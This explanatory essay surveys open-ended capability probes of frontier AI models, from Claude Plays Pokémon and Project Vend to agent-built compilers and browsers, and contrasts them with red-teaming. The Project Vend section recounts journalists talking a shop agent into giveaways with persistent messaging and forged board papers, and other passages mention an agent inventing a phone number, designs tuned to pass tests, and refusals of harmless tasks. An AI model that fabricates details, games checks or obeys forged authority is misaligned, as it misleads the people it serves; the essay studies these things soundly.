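# Open-ended capability probes of frontier AI models: how to run them and read the results

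## What an open-ended capability probe is

An open-ended capability probe tests what an AI model can do, and is built around a hard, loosely specified task or a period of free exploration. It has no fixed answer key, or no fixed list of questions, so people have to study what the model did and judge the result. Evaluators mostly run these probes on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The more familiar kind of test, the benchmark, is a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring that lets researchers compare models. Frontier models now score near the top of many benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer reveal much about the models' limits. Probing also differs from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce what its developer's rules forbid.

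AI companies, universities and non-profit groups have run these probes. Their tasks have included writing a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run), managing a small shop, and playing a video game. The video game is the easiest to follow and introduces most of the basic terms.

### Claude Plays Pokémon

In February 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from the 1990s, and an employee streamed the attempt live. The player explores towns and caves, fights battles and collects badges by beating "gym leaders". A language model only takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs other software to play a game. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) lists the main parts as a basic memory, the pixels of the screen, and commands for pressing the buttons.

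This kind of software is called a scaffold, or often a harness. It turns the model into an agent, meaning a model that uses tools in a loop and decides its own next steps. In the Pokémon loop, the model received the current state of the game, wrote a paragraph of reasoning, chose a button press, and received the new state.

David Hershey, who built the Claude Pokémon project, told Engadget (*Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, 2025) that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. He didn't program a route through the game because that would have tested only how well Claude follows instructions, which he already knew. Claude often misread the pixel art, so he did help it by adding an overlay to the screen and a way to read facts directly from the game's memory.

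A run like this produces a log, the full record of instructions, reasoning, actions, tool outputs, errors and grading. Viewers of the stream could read the reasoning as it appeared. One entry that Engadget reproduces records an encounter with a wild Zubat (a bat-like creature) on the way to a map coordinate, and a plan to flee to save resources.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well at Pokémon by badge count, beating three gym leaders, while Claude 3.0 Sonnet, an older model, never got out of the house where the game begins. But on its second run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels. Landymore's *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* (2025) puts the figure at "nearly 80". *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), by Julian Bradshaw, who watched the stream, describes how the agent walked in loops, tried to talk to opponents it had already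 beaten, and searched solid walls for exits. On the third run it lost a battle, restarted outside the cave, and deleted its notes on the route because it wrongly concluded that it had already got through.

Bradshaw estimated that three badges took the agent perhaps 140 hours, against 26 hours for an average person to finish the whole game. The human figure is unreliable because it comes from a website that Bradshaw concedes is biased towards gamers. One commenter also recalled getting stuck, as a child, in the same room where Claude 3.0 Sonnet had failed.

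The most useful part of this result is the reason for the delay, which a count of badges would not show. The log shows at least two separate causes: the model misread the screen, and it lost track of what it had done. Only the second bears directly on Hershey's question about long tasks.

The result is also out of date. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, from raw screenshots with no maps or navigation aids. A blogger then repeated the opening stretch with a home-made scaffold. In qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), Fable 5 won its first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. In the log, the model noted which city to visit and whom to talk to 141 turns before it received the item for that errand, despite instructions not to rely on remembered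 knowledge of Pokémon. This is contamination, a model's exposure to a task's answers in training or elsewhere. Although this was one run by one person, it suggests a narrower claim, that Fable 5 can play a game from screenshots if it has read about the game. It doesn't show that the model can work out an unfamiliar game that way.

### Five levels of evaluation

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) arrange current methods of testing AI into five levels, from cheap and automatic to slow and labour-intensive. Their essay version, which has the same title, also explains what each level misses.

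| Level | Examples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | MMLU and GPQA, multiple-choice tests of knowledge | People rarely use a model by setting it multiple-choice questions, and frontier models have nearly run out of room to improve |
| Open-ended chat tests | WildBench, which draws on real users' requests | Anything longer than one exchange or a short conversation |
| Agent benchmarks that score only the outcome | SWE-bench (repairing real software), WebArena (tasks on websites) | How the agent reached its result, and whether the result is any good beyond passing the check |
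| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's Time Horizon, which rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish | Conditions outside a closed test environment with predefined tasks |
| Open-world evaluations | The compiler and the shop | Reproducibility, standard conditions and a fair ranking of models |

An open-world evaluation is one kind of open-ended capability probe. It consists of one or a few long, messy, real-world tasks, judged mainly by closely studying what the agent did. Open-ended capability probes also include free exploration and shorter tasks that have no answer key.

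Tests higher on the gradient are more realistic, but their results are harder to compare, so a higher level is not always better. A researcher comparing two models' ability to repair software should probably use a test from the middle. A test's level also depends as much on how people use it as on its tasks. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional assignments, for expert graders, which puts it close to the open-world end. But results for it commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model, which works much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

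### Where the boundary lies

To decide whether something counts as an open-world evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues use five loose criteria:

- Openness: the agent works in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms, and not in a sandbox (a closed environment built for the test).
- Length: a person would need days or weeks for the task, not minutes or hours.
- Number of tasks: there is one task, or so few that people can inspect each closely.
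- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: the verdict rests mainly on in-depth reading of logs and not on an average score.

Whether an evaluation counts as open-world depends on its overall fit with the criteria, not on any single one. Judging that fit can be difficult, as Claude Plays Pokémon shows. It fails on openness, since the game ran in a sandbox and nothing the agent did could affect anyone outside it. It passes easily on length and number of tasks, and people learned from it largely by watching the agent reason. Human intervention is harder to judge, because Kapoor and colleagues cite it in their text as one reason for including the run, but their survey table lists the human role as "setup-only". They still count the run as an open-world evaluation, which seems reasonable,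 but another evaluator could apply the same criteria and leave it out.

Whether a task counts as a probe also depends on its purpose. Anthropic has used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which is a real task in a real setting, but the main aim was to fix the flaws. Kapoor and colleagues would treat such work as an evaluation only if someone systematically and publicly documents the agent's part in it.

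### Why benchmarks mislead in both directions

The argument for doing this extra work is that the same benchmark score can overstate a model's ability in one respect and understate it in another.

A benchmark can overstate a model's capability because an automatic grader needs an exact specification of success, and a developer can train a model against any specification that exact. Much current training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. A benchmark has nearly the same structure, and Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for training. Even a developer who keeps the test questions out of training may train on tasks that closely resemble them, and the score is then weaker evidence of how the model will do on different kinds of work. Sometimes the questions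 also leak into the training data.

Scores can also reward the wrong habit. Always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but is harmful in a clinic. In software, Kapoor and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench in which many solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers. The audit is firmer evidence than the argument about training, because it compares scores with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code. The argument about training explains how scores could become inflated, but not by how much.

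Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do, mostly because of limited budgets and bad luck. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on the agents that wrote the compiler. A benchmark of a hundred tasks that size would cost $2 million for each model, so benchmark designers set shorter tasks and smaller budgets. A model that needs a large budget to succeed will then look incapable. Benchmarks also report averages over many tasks, but someone who wants early warning of a new ability needs to know the best a model can do with ample resources, because what is expensive and rare this year may soon be common.

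Incidental obstacles can also make an agent fail at a task it could otherwise complete. When it tries to make a purchase or submit a form, the website may show it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, or the agent may reach a limit on the number of requests. Nobody can watch hundreds of benchmark runs to clear these obstacles, so each one counts as a failure. In a single long run, a person can solve the puzzle, record the intervention, and let the agent continue.

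However, whether an obstacle is incidental depends on what the probe is meant to test. Hershey let Claude read the game's memory because he was studying long-running work, not vision. The same help would have invalidated the test if he had wanted to know whether the model could operate software by looking at a screen. Anthropic removed that help when it later made a claim about Fable 5's vision. Evaluators who don't decide in advance what they are testing can dismiss almost any failure as incidental.

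Short tests are still useful. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) accepts that the old approach of using text-only, easily graded problems that experts can solve in hours is outdated, but it still defends reasoning benchmarks for diagnosis. When an agent fails at a long practical task, poor reasoning is one possible cause, and a narrower test can examine it separately. The Pokémon run illustrates the need for such tests. After the model spent eighty hours in a cave, viewers disagreed about how much to blame on memory, vision or planning, and more hours of the same stream would not necessarily have settled the question.

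### Capability, propensity and uplift

A capability is something a model can do. A propensity is something it tends to do when it has several options. Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. A single run may contain evidence about more than one of these, and reports often confuse them.

When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, it succeeded, but it also invented a phone number for a form instead of asking for a real one. The published app demonstrates a capability. The invented number is much weaker evidence of propensity, because one instance can't show how often the agent would do the same again. A model's awareness of the test also matters more when judging propensity. A model that completes a hard task has the ability whether or not it recognised the test, but good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

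The two can also change independently from one model to the next. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, but in its automated assessment, the underlying model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

Uplift needs human participants. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, are concerned with harmful uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what search engines and other ordinary tools already provide. They recommend at least three conditions: people working without AI but with those ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is a ratio,

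U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI).

If unaided participants complete 10% of a task on average and assisted participants complete 50%, then U = 5. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. If unaided participants score zero and assisted participants do not, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. The ratio does not reflect absolute levels, so a rise from 1% to 5% also gives U = 5, though it may matter far less.

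A model can provide high uplift on a task without enabling anyone to complete it. In Anthropic's 2025 trials of tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, participants with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further than those without it, but every attempt contained errors serious enough to prevent success. Measuring uplift by comparing only people with and without a model can also miss what the model can do by itself. In a harmless programming exercise that included detecting a beach ball, Anthropic compared a human team using Claude, a human team without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 alone. The model alone did as well as or better than both teams.

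## How probing capability differs from red-teaming against a usage policy

Red-teaming in the narrow sense tests a model against its developer's usage policy, the company's rules on how its AI systems may be used. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such a policy generally prohibits more than the law does.

The term "red-teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attack on an organisation. AI developers often use it more broadly. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as a structured search, by people or by AI, for the risks that a new system might pose, and doesn't mention rules or attackers. OpenAI's guidance for software developers, *Red teaming*, uses the term more narrowly. It recommends evals (tests of a model or product) to measure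 whether a system behaves as intended, and red-teaming to see how it behaves under adversarial, abusive or unexpected inputs. Open-ended capability probes don't fit either category well, because often nobody has decided in advance what the model should do and nobody is attacking it.

| | Capability probe | Red-teaming against a usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do with good tools and a large enough budget? | Can someone get forbidden output from the system that users will meet? |
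| Opponent | None: the difficulty lies in the task | The tester, who works against the safeguards |
| Finding | A hard task the model completed, or a failure with a known cause | Forbidden output, and a way to reproduce it |
| When to stop | When more help, budget or attempts no longer improve the result | When time or money runs out, or when the developer needs to repair a fault |
| Who needs the result | People who plan around the model's abilities | The developer first, so that it can repair the fault |

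The main practical difference is that a capability tester helps the model, while a red-teamer works against its safeguards. A capability tester will fix a broken tool or rewrite an unclear instruction. If a red-teamer similarly switched off a safeguard that real users can't switch off, they would no longer be testing that safeguard.

In red-teaming against a usage policy, forbidden output alone may not count as a finding. OpenAI's (2026) public programme, which pays outsiders for reports of safety problems, excludes policy bypasses with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. For attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, the programme requires the behaviour to recur at least half the time, whereas a capability probe meant as early warning needs only one genuine success.

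A red-team finding can also depend on a policy that nobody has written yet. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how staff sort the examples after a round of testing. They check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example violates it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. A capability finding doesn't require that decision, because whether a model can write a compiler doesn't depend on the policy.

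A failed attempt is inconclusive in both methods. Other red-teamers, or the same ones with more time, might have found a violation, and a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools. The methods differ in what happens after a success. When red-teamers got past the defences against sexually explicit images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, OpenAI strengthened them before release, so any later test was of a different system. The methods also differ in how widely results are shared. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publicising a little-known way round a safeguard can speed up misuse. Capability results usually have a wider audience, although a detailed account of a dangerous ability carries some of the same risk.

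### Two readings of a refusal

Suppose a model refuses to answer a question about a virus. If the policy forbids the answer, a red-teamer records that the safeguard held. Someone probing the model's knowledge of biology learns almost nothing, because the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Capability evaluators therefore treat many refusals as spurious failures, meaning failures that are weak evidence about ability.

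The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much this choice can matter. Anthropic had placed classifiers in front of the model to detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that the system either refused a flagged request or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in its place, and 94th with 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

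Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. If both scores come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 supplied the difference of about 38 percentage points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions and answered at least 89% of the rest correctly (55.56 out of no more than 62.38). That figure covers only the questions that the classifiers let through, so it leaves out much of the chemistry and biology, the subjects a tester worried about weapons would most want to know about.

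An average can hide the problem. Across Vals AI's whole set of tests, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing firm, found that the weaker model replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index, mostly on science questions. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that substitute models produced about 4% of the output tokens, the small units of text a model generates. These figures don't show that interruptions halved, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens.

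A model can also refuse partway through a task. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data, found that on most of its benchmarks, more than half of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. The median such refusal came after four commands. Some of the blocked tasks were harmless, and a red-teamer shouldn't count those refusals as successes either, because the safeguard stopped a legitimate user.

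An outside tester may not know which part of a closed system blocked a response. Longpre and colleagues list three possibilities: a filter caught the request, the model declined, or the user interface cut off the answer. A red-teamer who only wants to know whether forbidden output reached the user can sometimes ignore the difference. But it matters a great deal for a capability probe, because the model never attempted the task if a filter stopped the request.

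A model that agrees to help with a forbidden task may still give wrong or useless instructions, so a broken safeguard does not prove a dangerous ability. Someone has to judge the quality of the answer separately, and Ahmad and colleagues expect human judges to need more expertise for this as models improve.

### Project Vend

Project Vend, in which Claude ran a shop, included both kinds of exercise. Anthropic set it up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the aim was to learn whether a model could keep working for days or weeks without human intervention.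 Andon Labs already had a simulated version of the business, and the two companies wanted to see how its results carried over to a real shop.

In the first phase, which lasted about a month, the agent lost money. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, but it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on inadequate prompts and business tools. If that is right, the losses are good evidence about this agent but much weaker evidence about the limits of the model.

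The customers also complicated the measurement. They were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, so its safeguards worked in those cases. But customers also talked it into giving discounts and free goods. This reduced the profit that was meant to indicate the agent's ability, but it wasn't a safeguard failure in the narrow sense, because no usage policy forbids discounts or free goods.

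For the second phase, the team used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. They gave the agent customer records, a web browser and constant access to each item's purchase cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. When customers dealt in good faith, the agent reliably found goods, priced them at a profit and completed sales.

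That result shows that a Claude-based agent could do much of a shopkeeper's commercial work. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of haggling. The team had also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite this second agent. People still stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, so the experiment didn't show that a model could run a shop alone.

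By then Anthropic's employees were also making fewer attempts to trick the agent, so the company invited the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to try. Anthropic describes this stage as red-teaming in an adversarial environment that it didn't control. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, wrote in an account republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima that the first version of the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then the Journal opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent to hold a giveaway. If she had stopped after 100 messages, the agent would have appeared to resist manipulation. It later approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and by then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

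The second version had a newer model and the chief-executive agent, and for a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced forged board papers that suspended all profit-making, and after some discussion both agents accepted them.

The newsroom exercise showed that persistent people could talk either version into giving away its stock. It couldn't show how often ordinary customers would manage this, or how well the agent would trade if nobody tried to manipulate it. It also didn't test the safeguards on the public versions of Claude, because Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Stern that the model in the shop had fewer of them. The cause of the collapse is uncertain. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent could lose track of its goals more easily because it had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at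 once. If so, part of the failure was a limit on ability, and a long series of honest conversations might have produced it too.

Stern considered the exercise a complete disaster, while Graham saw a list of things to fix. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, classifies the exercise as an unintentional failure after deployment. That label is misleading without the background that Anthropic had handed over the machine so reporters could try to break it.

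The findings about ability are also old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine business. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had finished it with an average balance of about $15,500 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. In simulation, these newer models were much better shopkeepers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the office, but their balances are not evidence that they would recognise a forged board paper.

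### Where the two overlap

External red teams also discover capabilities. Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks as one of four goals of OpenAI's external red-teaming, along with testing safeguards, bringing in expert knowledge and getting an independent assessment. Some of their sample questions for testers would also suit a capability probe, such as what a model can currently do in the natural sciences. Red-teamers working on GPT-4 found that it could encrypt and decrypt text, and OpenAI then built evaluations of whether one model could encode a message for another to decode. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice.

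Discoveries like these show that an ability exists, but they don't measure its strength. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that thorough elicitation, which means bringing out the best a model can do, may need deeper access than red-teamers normally have. A surprising red-team finding is probably best treated as a reason to begin a capability probe.

Anyone assessing a dangerous capability needs to estimate both what the model could do without its safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The version of the model being tested largely determines which of these a tester can estimate. OpenAI notes that testing an early model with no safeguards can reveal risks from new capabilities but won't necessarily find gaps in the planned protections.

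Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Fable 5, separates the two estimates unusually clearly because the company released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 has the classifiers and is open to the public. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant ones, and at launch only vetted partners could use it. In tests of skills such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers passed the work to that model. Fable 5's score alone would therefore understate what an attacker could gain by defeating the classifiers, while Mythos 5's would overstate what ordinary users can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both the model's hacking ability and its safeguards. Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult,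 though not impossible.

The capability estimate was less certain in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models. It also believed that, without safeguards, the model could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. When a developer is less sure about a capability, its case for release depends more on the safeguards, and therefore on the red-teaming that tests them.

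### What outside testers may do

Testers outside the company are also bound by its terms of service. Breaking the usage policy breaks those terms, and the company can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. Red-teamers inevitably run this risk because they try to obtain what the policy forbids. Someone testing whether a model can manage a shop runs little risk, but an automated filter may flag someone testing its knowledge of hacking or viruses as an attacker.

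Longpre and colleagues argued in March 2024 that these rules discourage research in the public interest. They reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal, and they asked developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would protect researchers from legal action if they work in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect them from account suspension, either by letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts or by creating a transparent appeals process. According to a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

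The argument about incentives is plausible, but much of the evidence for a chilling effect came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. That evidence shows that active researchers were worried, but not how much work they abandoned. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to policymakers, noting that the US Congress encouraged protections for security research while AI safety research had no equivalent.

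The changes since then have been partial and mostly voluntary. In 2022 the US Department of Justice had said it would stop charging people for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with independent security researchers, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims against them. This resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but HackerOne's announcement includes no explicit promise about account suspensions, the main concern of the technical half.

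Leading developers have kept more control over who tests what. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through applications and commissions their work, with some contributing as little as five to ten hours a year. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, researchers should do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability and should notify the company before making it public. OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), which are reserved for occasional private campaigns that researchers can apply to join.

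A safe harbour mainly helps red-teamers, because it lets them attack a classifier without fear of a lawsuit. It doesn't help a capability tester whose questions the classifier blocks. That tester needs authorised access to a version of the model with fewer safeguards, as the UK institute had. How much access outside checkers should get is a separate dispute. Anthropic also lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply to its Cyber Verification Program if the cybersecurity safeguards obstruct their work.

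Ordinary commercial terms can also prevent a capability test. Anyone using Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluation because this retention would have exposed its private questions.

An evaluator whose agent opens accounts or buys goods on someone else's website has to check that website's rules, whatever the model's developer has agreed to. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, and OpenAI requires anyone testing its agents' connections to outside tools to follow any third party's terms.

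## Choosing what to test

Evaluators should decide what claim a probe will test before they choose the task. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model can do a task at least once under good conditions, that it does so reliably, and that it does so in ordinary use. Each claim needs a different design, and good evidence for one may be almost useless for another.

Kapoor and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether an agent could publish an iPhone app in Apple's App Store at all, so they made the conditions favourable. They spent about eight hours of their own time and $50 on setting up the agent, did two dry runs to find faults in the scaffold, and let the agent ask for help. It published one app, which was enough to warn Apple that spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand. Occasional failures hardly matter to a spammer, who can discard them and has to set up the software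 only once.

A company that wants an agent to handle its app releases needs to know how often the agent fails. To measure this, evaluators would need to do many runs with the same starting conditions, budget and help, and report all of them. Rarer failures take more runs to detect. Kapoor and colleagues made one full run, which isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. A rising average score wouldn't be enough either, because earlier research by several members of the group found that agents' reliability had improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

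Results obtained under these favourable conditions may not hold in ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues gave the agent wide permissions on a Mac and restarted its software after a crash, which some ordinary developers might not manage. To test ordinary use, evaluators could recruit ordinary developers, have them use the product at its usual settings and price, and count every CAPTCHA, refusal and abandoned attempt as part of the result.

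The hard part of the task should also be the part that tests the ability in question. Kapoor and colleagues asked for a simple breathing-exercise app because others had already studied agents' programming closely, and they were more interested in the certificates, forms and review that come afterwards. With a complicated app, they might not have known whether a failure came from the programming or the paperwork. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, however, so the researchers didn't see how the agent would respond to one, which was part of what they wanted to learn.

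### Opposite verdicts on a compiler and a browser

Two programming projects from early 2026 drew sharply different reactions. Kapoor and colleagues think this was partly because neither project clearly specified what it was measuring.

One was the C compiler, which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on in parallel for two weeks. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they wrote 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it had a 99% pass rate on most standard test suites. But its output was less efficient than that of GCC, an established free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also depended on GCC for some steps, including the final ones that turn a compiler's output into a runnable program.

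In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, calls the project a milestone and compares the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also thinks several design choices served to pass the tests, so the compiler probably won't work well on programs unlike those in its test suite. Users complained that, as supplied, it failed to compile "hello world", the trivial program beginners write first.

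These judgements are compatible because the project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they can produce a compiler people would want to use. Carlini's stated aim was to find what models can "just barely achieve" so that people can prepare for what models will later do reliably. For that aim, the dependence on GCC matters fairly little. But Carlini explains this about halfway through the post, after an introduction that instead emphasises the design of software for long-running agents.

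The browser was even harder to judge. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had agents write a web browser called FastRender. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's stated aim was to see how far agents could get with projects that take human teams months, but Lin doesn't specify in the post what the browser had to be able to do.

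Two days later, a pseudonymous programmer published a hostile review, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). The programmer reported going back through about 100 successive versions of the code without finding one that compiled cleanly. The review proposes that, at a minimum, the browser should compile and display a trivial web page.

Fortune magazine's coverage was much more favorable. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) asked whether agents could keep working together for days without drifting from the task, and concluded that they mostly could, but noted that the browser was buggy and incomplete.

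A third assessment, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), rated the code's maintainability at 1.3 stars out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. Changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The company sells software for this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding poor code, but it also called the process extremely impressive and concluded that the verdict depends on the reader's expectations.

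In an interview after the first criticism, Lin explained that Cursor never meant the browser to be usable and wanted to observe how a large number of agents worked together (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). In a demonstration, the browser displayed pages from Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly and without JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. One agent had turned JavaScript off while others were still working on it.

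The interview also suggests why so many versions failed to compile. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of changes an hour, and Lin let them introduce small errors because checking every change would have slowed them all down. Agents usually fixed an error within a few changes, but new errors appeared at a steady rate, so the project could have been making real progress even while many versions in a row were broken. Cursor could have avoided much of the dispute by planning a final stage in which the agents stopped adding features, fixed the errors and marked one version as the result.

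The claim that the agents had built the browser "from scratch" was also unclear. They had used an existing page layout library and JavaScript engine. Lin admitted to never specifying which parts they should write themselves, so the run doesn't show whether they could have written those two components.

Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the hostile reviewer, embedding-shapes, then built a working rival browser by directing a single agent for three days. It has 20,000 lines of Rust and uses no outside Rust libraries. The comparison shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of what agents achieve. It doesn't show that Cursor's many agents were unnecessary, because a person guided the single agent, whereas Cursor's staff could only stop theirs.

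### What to fix before the run

Evaluators can prevent much of this confusion by deciding before a run what counts as success, how much the agent may spend, what help it may receive and when the run ends. The three projects differed in how much of this they decided in advance.

| | iPhone app | C compiler | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The app appears in the App Store | A list of requirements, including the ability to compile Linux, with no pass mark | None beyond building a browser from scratch |
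| Budget | Deliberately high; about $1,000 in the end | No stated limit; just under $20,000 in the end | No stated limit; Lin mentions trillions of tokens |
| Permitted help | The agent could ask for help, and staff counted each intervention | No internet access; Carlini improved the tests as problems appeared | No steering during a run; no rule about outside libraries |
| Stopping rule | The app's publication | None built in: the agents' loop runs until something ends it | A judging agent decided after each cycle whether to continue |

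A success criterion should cover everything evaluators intend to claim. The App Store criterion was clear, and Apple's reviewers applied it independently. But the published app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its store listing included a badly formatted screenshot. The result supports the claim that an agent can get an app published, but claiming that it can make a polished app would need another criterion.

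Carlini began by requiring the compiler to have no dependencies, optimise its output, be compatible with GCC, compile Linux and support several kinds of processor. The agents met some of these requirements fully and others only in part. The compiler would have failed the criterion "builds a working Linux system without calling GCC", but would have passed one that allowed GCC for the final steps and some start-up code. Either test would have been reasonable, but readers needed to know which one Carlini had chosen.

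Evaluators should record spending by stage as well as in total. Building and submitting the app cost only about $25 of the $1,000. Most of the rest was spent checking every few minutes, for ten days, whether Apple had approved it. Using the total to estimate a spammer's costs would therefore give a figure that is far too high. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that when an agent fails, evaluators measure whether a larger budget brings it closer to finishing.

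Permitted help is the hardest of the four to define. Carlini's agents worked without active human intervention, meaning that nobody wrote code for them or assigned their next task. But Carlini put most of the effort into their tests and environment, and kept improving both. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result broke, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug.

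An expert's diagnosis of this kind is acceptable in a test of what agents can do under good conditions. But it narrows the conclusion, because the agents succeeded with an expert redesigning their tests and might not have found that solution themselves. A plan should therefore distinguish between removing an incidental obstacle, improving the agent's surroundings and helping with the task itself.

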